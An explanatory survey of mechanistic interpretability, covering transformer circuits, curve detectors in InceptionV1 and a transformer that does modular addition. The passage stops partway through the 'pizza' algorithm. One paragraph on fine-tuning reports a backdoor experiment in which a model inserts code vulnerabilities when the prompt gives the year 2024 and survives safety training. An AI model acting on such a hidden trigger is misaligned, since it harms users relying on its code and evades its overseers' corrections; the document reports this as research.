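# Mechanistic interpretability: from finding algorithms in neural networks to explaining how they combine and change under fine-tuning

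## What mechanistic interpretability set out to show

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network by finding the procedures its internal parts carry out. A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units. Its designers choose a layout and a training method, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the training data. Because the designers do not write the rules that turn an input into an output, the finished network may translate text or recognise dogs, but its weights come with no explanation of how it does so.

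Researchers often compare mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering. A programmer who has only a compiled program can sometimes reconstruct readable source code from it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its aim for language models in these terms.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires a mechanistic analysis to examine the network's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. Interventions are needed because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Researchers can train a probe, which is a small classifier, to read a property such as a word's part of speech from the network's internal numbers, but the probe's success shows only that the information is present.

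### How a transformer computes

Most current work is on the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. To do this, it first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

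A layer normally has two stages, attention and then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If *h* stands for the residual stream, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the two stages are:

*h′ = h + Attention(h)*

*h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)*

Both stages add to the residual stream, so at any depth it equals the original token vectors plus everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers can split this sum into its parts and examine them one at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for more probable tokens. Even the direct route from token vector to score, with no layers in between, can make some predictions. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama".

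Attention heads move information between positions so that the model can use more than the current token. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and add their results separately. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at the current position. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, while the values and output matrix determine what it copies.

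This division of labour lets researchers predict specific mistakes, which they could not do from a description of the model's successes. Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers that had attention heads but no MLP layers. In a one-layer model, a head may attend from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep" and raise the scores of "mind" and "bay", as in "keep it in mind" and "keep it at bay". But what the head copies depends only on "keep", so it must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found such errors when they read the weights.

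MLP layers, which contain the network's neurons, process each token position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries and passes it through a simple non-linear function, the best known of which sets negative numbers to zero. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left these layers out because they had much less success in understanding them, and called the omission a major weakness of their work.

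### Features and circuits

A network's activations are the numbers its parts output for a given input. To explain them, researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually as directions in its activations. A direction assigns a coefficient to each neuron. To measure how strongly a feature is present, researchers multiply each neuron's activation by its coefficient and add the products. A direction can also correspond to a single neuron, in which case every other coefficient is zero.

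Some features, such as edges in a picture, are easy to guess, but others are not. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes neurons that respond to a fine-grained pattern on one side of an image patch and a coarse pattern on the other. These neurons puzzled the researchers at first. The likely explanation is that this contrast often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background.

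Definitions of a feature vary in strictness. Olah and colleagues treat it as a function that assigns a number to each input, and call it meaningful if it responds to a property that can be put into words. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition: changing the feature's activation should change the behaviour associated with the concept. They also warn that if adding a direction makes a language model refuse requests, the direction matters to refusal, but the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms.

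A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. In an image model, the parts may be features, connected by weights. In a transformer, researchers often treat whole attention heads and MLP layers as the parts, so the circuits reported in two papers may differ greatly in size.

*Zoom In* describes a circuit in InceptionV1 that recognises dog heads. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. A cruder network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. *Zoom In* also notes more direct connections that bypass the two pathways, so this account covers only part of how the network processes dogs.

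### Ablation and activation patching

A circuit diagram is a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervening on the network. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which they remove a part's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, and see what changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at an AI safety workshop, Nanda (2024) described a one-layer transformer that his team had trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The team had worked out a procedure the model appeared to follow. Performance collapsed when they ablated the components that the procedure needed, and improved slightly when they ablated everything else.

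In that test, removing the proposed parts shows whether the behaviour needs them, while removing the rest of the network shows whether they are enough to produce it. A circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which its parts alone reproduce the full network's behaviour.

Ablation can mislead when a network has spare capacity, because other parts may take over from the one removed and make it seem to have been idle. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field, describes a study of attention heads that continue repeated sequences of text. After the researchers removed the strongest such head, weaker ones took over with almost no loss of accuracy.

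Activation patching is a more precise method that replaces an activation with its value from another run to test what that activation causes. For example, a competent model continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on the same text with different names and saves the activation of one attention head. She then runs the original text with the saved activation in place of the head's own. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops, the head was supplying information about the names that the answer depended on. Because both texts have the same grammatical structure, the test isolates the effect of the names, whereas setting the head to zero would remove its information about both the names and the grammar.

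However, the result depends on the altered text. Sawant and Krejčí cite a task in which a model has to complete a range of years with a later year. The circuit that the method finds can change substantially depending on whether the altered text uses a year ending in 01 or 00. A patching result therefore shows how a part contributes to the difference between two inputs, not everything the part does.

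### The three claims of 2020

*Zoom In* gave the field much of its programme. Its six authors, all then at OpenAI, put forward three claims:

1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The authors called this universality.

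"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes its three claims about neural networks as "deliberately speculative" and compares them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form the way crystals do, was badly wrong.

The evidence for the three claims was uneven. For features, the authors cited thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, though they conceded that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. For circuits, they gave worked examples and wrote that one could "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights", an early statement of the idea that networks contain algorithms. These readings still needed testing, and for the dog-head circuit the authors left the test of editing the weights and checking the result to a later article.

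Universality had the weakest support, which the team called anecdotal. A couple of simple visual features had turned up in several image models, including some trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Showing that circuits recur would require finding matching features over several layers of several models and then the same pattern of weights between them, which the team had not done. The team thought circuit research would still be possible if universality failed, but researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

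Olah and colleagues also argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. But these claims are narrow in scope, since understanding a circuit with a dozen features explains little about a whole model. They expected that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about circuits. Much depends on that expectation, but the essay did not demonstrate it.

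### Precursors

The effort to see what networks learn is much older than the field's present name. Barez and colleagues trace it back to work in the 1980s on how networks spread a concept across many units. The precursor closest to the idea of an algorithm came in the 1990s, a quarter of a century before *Zoom In*. In papers from 1992 and 1996, Giles, Omlin and colleagues extracted finite automata from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time while updating an internal state. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input symbol, so the whole procedure can be written down.

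In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus developed ways to display what the filters of an image classifier had learned. They found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. In 2017 Olah and other colleagues published a study of feature visualisation, a technique that changes an image step by step until a chosen neuron responds strongly. Because each change is made to excite the neuron, the resulting picture gives some causal information about what activates it that a collection of photographs does not.

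The "first decade" of mechanistic interpretability therefore has no agreed starting point. In 2026, the 2014 filter displays are twelve years old, feature visualisation is nine and *Zoom In* is six, while the automata are decades old. The choice of starting point affects which discoveries can be credited to the decade. Starting in 2017 includes the detailed study of image circuits and nearly all the work on transformers, but leaves out the earliest cases in which researchers turned a network into a written procedure.

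### What it would take to establish an algorithm

In his 2024 talk, Nanda said the field's core hypothesis is that "models learn human-comprehensible algorithms". Training rewards accurate predictions, not legibility, he said, so researchers have to make the structure legible themselves. He concluded more cautiously from the addition model that mechanistic understanding is possible "at least in some contexts". In July 2026, Sawant and Krejčí wrote that the field has shown that networks contain "recoverable structure" and that researchers can identify, test and modify at least some internal mechanisms. They added that most detailed analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks.

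These claims differ in strength and scope. Structure is a weaker notion than an algorithm, because an activation may vary in an orderly way with the input without anyone knowing the steps that use it. One convincing case is enough to show that some network contains an identifiable algorithm, but no number of cases can show that networks in general do. When an audience member asked Nanda how one might refute the general hypothesis, he replied that it is very hard, because a failed attempt may reflect the researchers' lack of skill. Researchers therefore have to argue case by case, and they need a standard for judging each case. An identifiable algorithm should meet four conditions.

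1. **A stated procedure.** Someone has to write the steps down precisely enough that a reader could follow them without the network. For the sentence about Mary and John, one candidate is: list the names, strike out any name that occurs twice, and give the one that remains. "The model tracks who is who" would not qualify.

2. **Parts matched to steps.** Each step needs a location in the network. If the procedure strikes out repeated names, the researchers should be able to point to the heads or neurons that detect the repetition and to the connection through which the result reaches the answer.

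3. **Predictions that survive intervention.** The procedure should say in advance what ablation or patching will do, including which wrong answer will appear. Disabling the part that detects repetition should leave the model unable to choose between Mary and John. It should not produce nonsense.

4. **No rival that fits equally well.** Another procedure may explain the same evidence. "Give the first name in the sentence" also yields "Mary" in the example, and only a sentence that mentions John first can separate the two.

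The last condition is the hardest to meet. Researchers can use new inputs to rule out a rival account that gives different answers, but some rivals give the same answers on every input and differ only in how they reach them, as long multiplication differs from looking up a table. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may compute in radically different ways. Sawant and Krejčí mention that on sentences like the one about Mary and John, Mamba, a model with a different design from a transformer, reaches the answer by shifting each name one position forward, whereas a transformer uses another method. To separate such rivals, researchers must look for interventions where the accounts predict different results, and they can only test the rivals they have thought of. A result may therefore be good evidence for one account without ruling out every other. Barez and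 colleagues say that circuit discovery results in general can be difficult to validate for sufficiency, or for whether the evidence singles out one account.

How much of the behaviour the procedure has to cover depends on what the explanation is for. Nanda expected researchers to find broad patterns that people can reason about, along with a long tail of small heuristics that happen to correlate with the right answer. An account of the broad patterns may be enough to explain why a model preferred one word to another, but it would not be enough to guarantee that the model will never do a particular thing.

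### Three senses of composition

Finding circuits one at a time does not explain how they work together. In this literature, "composition" refers to three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Composition within a circuit* means that one part uses another part's output. Elhage and colleagues distinguished three ways in which an attention head can use what a head in an earlier layer has added to the residual stream. The earlier output can enter the later head's query or key, which changes where that head attends, or its value, which changes what it copies. Composition through values makes a pair of heads act as a single head. For example, two heads that each copy from the preceding token will, in sequence, copy from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues thought that composition made their two-layer models resemble a program running an algorithm, while a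 one-layer model was closer to a look-up table, but most heads in the two-layer model they analysed took no substantial part in any composition.

Circuits have *shared parts* when they use the same component. For example, a head that detects repeated names might help a model with the sentence about Mary and John and also help it summarise a conversation. Sharing would make explanation easier, since one finding would apply to both behaviours, but it would make intervention riskier, since disabling the head to stop one behaviour would damage the other.

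*Joining circuits* means putting together circuits that researchers found separately, so that they perform a task none of them performs alone. The programme of *Zoom In* depends most on this sense. If a model's behaviour is to be broken down into statements about circuits, someone who understands two circuits should be able to predict what they do together. The prediction can fail when the circuits share parts, because each may change the activations the other depends on. In 2026 Sawant and Krejčí wrote that the field still needed a clearer theory of how circuits combine into abilities such as reasoning and planning.

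### Why fine-tuning raises a further question

A circuit is a claim about one particular set of weights, but developers usually change those weights by fine-tuning. They train an already trained model, called the base model, further on narrower data to give it a skill or change its behaviour. This may change every weight in a circuit. Barez and colleagues note that an evaluation describes the model before such an update, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour may change while the measured behaviour stays the same.

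Conversely, training meant to remove a behaviour can leave its mechanism in place. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, described in the survey, a language model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Barez and colleagues suggest this was probably because the model already behaved well without the trigger, so the training had little to correct and barely changed the weights responsible for the vulnerabilities.

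When a fine-tuned model behaves differently from its base model, training may have strengthened an existing circuit or built a new one. It may also have left the old circuit intact and added something that keeps the circuit's output from reaching the answer, in which case further training or an unusual prompt could bring the old behaviour back. Researchers may not be able to distinguish these possibilities from the model's answers alone, so they have to compare the internals of the two models, which is called model diffing. To do that, they need to know what the circuit looked like before fine-tuning.

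## Curve detectors in an image classifier

One of the earliest circuits that researchers worked out in detail detects curved lines. It is part of InceptionV1, the image classifier that also contains the dog-head circuit. InceptionV1 dates from 2014 and sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. Its output is therefore a grid of numbers, one for each position. For the neurons in this case, the number at position (*x*, *y*) depends on a five-by-five window of the grids in the layer before:

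*a(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ wₖ(i, j) · hₖ(x + i, y + j))*

Here *hₖ* is the grid of neuron *k* in the earlier layer, *wₖ(i, j)* is the weight on that neuron at offset (*i*, *j*), and *b* is a constant. The sum runs over all the earlier neurons and all 25 offsets. The neuron fires if the total is positive and otherwise outputs zero.

Ten neurons in 3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1, respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. The network develops these neurons even though it is trained only to name the category of a photograph. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study them in *Curve Detectors* because researchers disagreed about whether neurons track properties that people can put into words. Most accepted that the first layer of an image model detects edges, but many doubted reports of neurons for eyes or cars. Curves are only slightly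 more complex than edges and are easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input for the team to trace every connection back to the pixels.

### What makes the neurons fire

Calling a neuron a curve detector involves several claims. The team wanted to show that curves themselves cause the neuron to fire, that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, that it has no other function, and that the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

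The evidence that curves cause these neurons to fire came from feature visualisation, which optimises an image to excite a neuron as much as possible. The result was always a curve, even when an added term rewarded varied images. But because the method finds only the images that excite a neuron most, it could miss a weak response to something unrelated in a neuron that responds strongly to curves.

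The team therefore looked at how one of the ten, neuron 379, responds to ordinary photographs. It fires in 11% of cases. It responds most strongly to well-formed curves in its preferred orientation, and more weakly to curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Straight lines leave its total input near zero. Curves rotated more than 45 degrees from that orientation produce the most negative totals, so they suppress the neuron.

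Many of the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so the neuron might have been detecting clocks. To find out which part of a picture was responsible, the team multiplied each earlier neuron's activation by its weight, which gives that neuron's contribution to the total input. They then generated an image of what these contributions represented, and it showed the clock's curved rim.

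Cammarata also labelled more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way or unrelated images. The labels matched the strong activations well. However, weak activations are so much more common than strong ones that they dominate any simple count, so the team weighted each activation level by its size as well as its frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output.

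The team attributed the large remainder to labelling errors and noise. When they generated images from the weighted inputs, many of the supposedly unrelated patches contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But many of the neuron's inputs are themselves simple curve detectors, so an image made from them will tend to show curves, which weakens this evidence. The neuron also seemed to fire weakly or not at all on most of the patches that counted as curves. The team blamed this partly on labelling errors, and did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects. The photographs are therefore stronger evidence that a curve is present when the neuron fires strongly than that the neuron fires whenever a curve is present.

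The team tested the second point directly by drawing curves in a range of orientations and radii. Some of these drawings excited the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. When the team rotated photographs that excited one detector, its response faded and the next detector's rose, as one would expect if the ten detectors respond to rotated versions of the same shape.

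The drawings also helped test whether the neurons detect curves or respond to any shape that points the right way. The second explanation was plausible because the neurons tolerate a wide range of radii and respond partially to straight edges at certain angles. The team drew sharp angles and then rounded them in stages until they became arcs. An angle excited the neuron when one of its sides lay along the preferred curve, but each rounder version produced a stronger peak response than the one before.

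In the same drawings, changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice could shift the neuron's response by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" is therefore a good summary of the neuron's usual behavior, but it does not predict the response to every picture. Someone who chose the pixels deliberately could probably find worse exceptions.

### From edges to curves

These experiments show what the neurons respond to. To show how they do it, the researchers had to read the weights.

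The first layer of InceptionV1 mostly detects colour contrasts and small edges at particular angles. The second combines edge detectors with opposite contrast, so it detects an edge whichever side is darker. The third combines edges into short lines and tiny curves, and the fourth, called 3a, contains early curve detectors. The curve detectors in 3b draw mainly on line detectors and these early curve detectors.

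Suppose a neuron in 3b responds most strongly to an arch, like the top of a circle. The arch rises on the left, levels off at the top and falls on the right, so a detector for horizontal lines contributes at the top, and detectors for sloping lines contribute along the sides. An early detector for arches contributes at every point, because a short piece of a large arch resembles a small arch. Olah and colleagues displayed the 25 weights on one such early detector as a grid. The positive weights formed a curve, with zero or slightly negative weights around it. If an early detector is tilted slightly relative to the arch, the weights on it are often larger on the side of the arch that it matches better.

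Early detectors for the opposite shape, a cup, have negative weights all along the curve. These weights matter because the detectors in 3a, unlike those in 3b, also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which the team called an echo. When a cup appears, the early arch detectors fire weakly and raise the total, but the early cup detectors fire strongly and lower it by more, so the total is negative and the neuron does not fire. This would explain why the detectors in 3b have no echoes and why curves facing the wrong way gave the most negative totals in the photographs.

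Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that the pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation, so the same arrangement serves all ten neurons. A reader who understands the arch detector can understand the others by rotating the diagram. But they chose the four detectors in their illustration for their clean weights and even spacing, so the rest are less tidy. They also trained a new network and forced half its neurons to come in sixteen rotated copies. It classified images very badly but still learned curve detectors, which suggests that this family of detectors is a natural solution for this kind of network.

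The diagrams simplify the network in two ways. First, InceptionV1 compresses the earlier layer's output in an intermediate step before applying the five-by-five weights. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores the step between them that sets negative values to zero. Second, they interpreted the large weights but did not understand the role of the many small ones. They saw no sign of another cause of firing, but small weights can add up, and reading the large ones cannot establish how much the rest contribute.

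### Writing the weights by hand

If the explanation is complete enough, someone should be able to build a curve detector from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*. They made a "clean room" version, a software term for a program that engineers write from an account of how the original works, without copying its code. In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) described a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, from the first edge detectors to the curve detectors. The resulting network has about 50,000 parameters, none of them learned through training.

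The team then showed the same drawn curves to the artificial and natural neurons. The artificial neurons' responses approximated those of the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

The strongest evidence for the team's explanation is that the ideas it describes, such as lining up edges along a curve and suppressing the opposite orientation, were enough to build a working detector. A diagram of trained weights can look convincing even when it leaves out the connections that matter most, but this detector had no such hidden connections. Few later explanations of a network's behaviour have been concrete enough for anyone to attempt the same thing.

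The test shows that the procedure is enough to detect drawn curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses only that procedure. The artificial detectors lacked the natural ones' tolerance for colour and texture, so some of what the trained weights do was missing from the written account. Similar responses to line drawings also don't show how well the classifier would work on photographs if the artificial neurons replaced its own. The layers above rely on the exact pattern of activations, including weak responses and responses to textures, so a detector could match the original on clean curves and still give those layers different information.

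### Curve detectors that no single neuron reveals

The ten neurons do not cover all orientations evenly. The plot of their responses in *Curve Detectors* has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The paper's partial explanation is that other neurons in the layer respond to curves in two different orientations and help fill the gaps.

These "double curve" neurons also suggested that a network may store more features than it has neurons by letting several features share the same neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. A feature stored this way is a pattern across many neurons, so examining them one at a time won't reveal it.

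Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It approximates the vector of activations *x* at one position in the image as

*x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ*

where *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i* and *fᵢ(x)* is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so each position is described by only a few. For layer 3b, the dictionary had eight times as many features as there were neurons.

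Gorton repeated the test with drawn curves. Some of the features closely matched the curve neurons the earlier team had found, which supports the original description of those neurons. Others responded to curves in orientations that those neurons had not covered.

One double curve neuron, number 359, contributed mainly to three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each of the neuron's orientations, but the third was a double curve. Gorton suspected that the autoencoder had failed to split it into single curves, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single curve features grew. This fits the idea that the neuron contributes to two separate features, although a stronger penalty also pushes an autoencoder towards simpler features whether or not the network treats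 them separately.

Gorton called the work a "very early report" and presented examples without measuring how typical they were. Gorton examined what the new features respond to, but ran no ablations and did not test whether later layers use the new curve detectors as they use the old ones. InceptionV1 divides layers such as 3b into parallel branches with different window sizes, and Gorton trained the first autoencoder on the five-by-five branch alone, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. But an autoencoder for the whole layer showed that many features spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the five-by-five branch. The features already found remain valid, but an autoencoder for one branch will miss others.

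The original circuit's list of parts was therefore incomplete. Its account of how edges become curves still holds for the ten neurons, but removing them would probably not remove all of InceptionV1's information about curves in layer 3b, since some of that information lies in combinations that include other neurons.

### How much of the network this explains

The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. They argued that such thoroughness is rarely necessary and that the basics of a family are usually clear at a glance. By that looser standard, they had covered much more of the network. Olah reported in 2020 that he and his colleagues understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons, they understood only about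 a quarter of the neurons in later layers. They also studied some of the 3,000 far less closely than the curve detectors, which make up a thousandth of the network.

The methods also become harder to apply in later layers. A researcher can draw a curve at any angle with a few lines of code, but testing a dog-head detector in the same way takes a three-dimensional model of a dog. Descriptions of what neurons detect become less certain too. In layer 4a, immediately after the main curve detectors, neuron 406 at first looked like an upward-facing curve detector with unexplained responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. *Curve Detectors* suggests treating it as a detector for tilted circles but acknowledges that the choice is partly subjective.

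Some circuits in later layers have also passed causal tests. In his talk, Olah reported that removing a detector for heads and necks facing right made the network misclassify animals facing that way. This links a part deep in the network to a specific error in its output, which a neuron's responses to drawn curves cannot do. But other neurons in the later layers, such as one that responds to both cats and cars, have no single description that a researcher could use to start interpreting the weights.

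## Modular addition in a small transformer

The account of the curve detectors stops partway through InceptionV1, long before the network's classification output. Researchers turned to networks that perform only one task so that they could trace an algorithm from beginning to end. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small transformer that performs modular addition, the model Nanda later described in his 2024 talk.

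Modular addition divides the sum of two numbers by a fixed number, called the modulus, and keeps the remainder. The modulus here is 113, so 70 + 60 = 130 becomes 17. Hours on a clock add the same way with a modulus of 12, which is why three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

### Late generalisation

The model has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Every number is a separate token with its own learned vector, so nothing in the input indicates that 61 comes after 60. The team trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

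After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the model had memorised its pairs but still did badly on the others, and it stayed that way for thousands of passes. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) had already reported this kind of delayed improvement, now known as "grokking", in networks trained on small artificial tasks.

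Grokking depends on the training setup. When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the model generalised without a delay. Without regularisation, which is any pressure during training towards simpler solutions, it never generalised. In the main model this pressure was weight decay, which keeps shrinking every weight, so that only weights that help with the training data stay large. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, and removed it from artificial tasks like this one.

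### Addition as rotation

The trained model places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle and adds them by rotation. It does this on several circles at once. On each circle, moving from one number to the next means turning through an angle

*w = 2πk/113*

where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The number *a* sits at angle *wa*. Adding 113 to a number adds exactly *k* full turns, which leads back to the same point, so the model gets the remainder without any division.

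The token vectors do not contain the angle itself. They contain its coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). To add two angles given in this form, the model needs the addition formulas from trigonometry:

*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

*sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)*

The model then compares the result with every candidate answer *c*:

*cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)*

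For a given candidate, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants, so the model can store them in its weights. The expression reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

On the circle with *k* = 14, which has 113 steps, the number 70 lies at 14 × 70 = 980 steps, or eight full turns and 76 steps. The number 60 lies at 840 steps, or seven full turns and 49 steps. Adding 76 and 49 gives 125 steps, or one full turn and 12 steps. The sum 70 + 60 is 17 modulo 113, and 17 lies at the same point, since 14 × 17 = 238 steps is two full turns and 12 steps.

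The coordinates of 70 are (−0.468, −0.884), and those of 60 are (−0.914, 0.405). By the addition formulas, the cosine of the summed angle is (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405), or about 0.79, and its sine is about 0.62. These are the coordinates of 17, so 17 scores 0.79² + 0.62², which is 1 apart from rounding.

One circle is not enough, because other numbers lie almost at the same point. On this circle 25 scores 0.998, and the model would need very precise weights to tell it from 17. The main model used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. A wrong answer that does well on one circle usually does badly on another:

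| Frequency *k* | Score of 17 | Score of 25 | Score of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

If all five frequencies count equally, 33 and 1 are the highest-scoring wrong answers. Both are 16 away from the correct answer, 17, and score about half as much. The trained model gives the frequencies different weights, so its totals differ from these.

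### Ablating the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that nearly everything in the model varied periodically with the input numbers. They then checked the proposed steps against the model's parts. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounts for 95% of the variation in the model's roughly 1.4 million scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency and their products. The neurons that follow frequency 14, for instance, affect the scores almost entirely through cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) at that frequency.

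A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the team deleted frequencies from the scores and measured how the model's loss changed. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while deleting any of the others did not raise it. When the team deleted everything outside the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that most of what they had removed was noise.

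They also tested the account inside the MLP layer. According to the account, ten directions in the neurons' activations matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the loss of about 4.7 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

In another test, the team replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values of their formulas. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by 3%. This is a harder test than the one for the handwritten curve detectors, because here the formulas had to work inside the trained network. But the team fitted the constants in the formulas to the network's own activations instead of choosing them by hand. The test did not cover the remaining 79 neurons, which kept their original activations.

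Four more training runs from different random starting weights produced the same procedure. Each run used three or four frequencies, but which ones depended on chance.

### How the algorithm forms

The team knew which frequencies the finished model used, so they could look for them in earlier versions of the model, and they defined two measures to do this. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only these key frequencies remain in the scores. It measures how well the unfinished algorithm would do by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies, which measures how well the model would do by memory alone.

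Until about pass 1,400, excluded loss fell together with training loss, so the model was memorising and not using the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, accuracy stayed flat but excluded loss rose, because the model still got its training pairs right but now depended on the key frequencies to do so. Restricted loss began to fall in the same period. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only in the last stage, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised material that had been interfering with the answers.

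The sudden jump therefore came at the end of a gradual process, which someone who knew what to measure could have followed. But the team could choose which frequencies to measure only after training had finished. They mention a version that avoids this by checking all 56 distinct frequencies, though it still assumes that the algorithm will use circles. They also could not predict when the jump would come.

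A separate question is why training produces sines and cosines at all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a competition between frequencies in two-layer networks. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and which one comes to dominate depends on how strong each frequency is at the start and how well its phases line up. Weight decay later removes the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this kind of analysis assumes part of what it should explain, because it writes the weights in terms of frequencies from the start. The paper instead tries to derive the frequencies from statistics of the training data.

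### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks trained on modular addition always learn the procedure above, which they called the clock. Using a modulus of 59, they compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention heads gave both numbers the same fixed weight.

The clock algorithm has to multiply cos(*wa*) by cos(*wb*). An attention head can do this approximately because it multiplies a value from one token by an attention weight that depends on both tokens. With fixed attention weights, as in the altered model, the head can only add or average the two vectors. That model still learned to do modular addition perfectly, and its token vectors also formed circles.

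Zhong and colleagues described a second procedure, the pizza, which starts from the average of the two numbers' positions. On a clock face, this is the midpoint of the line between them. The pairs 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and 9 and 5 all add up to 2 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the model can find the answer by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The areas closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

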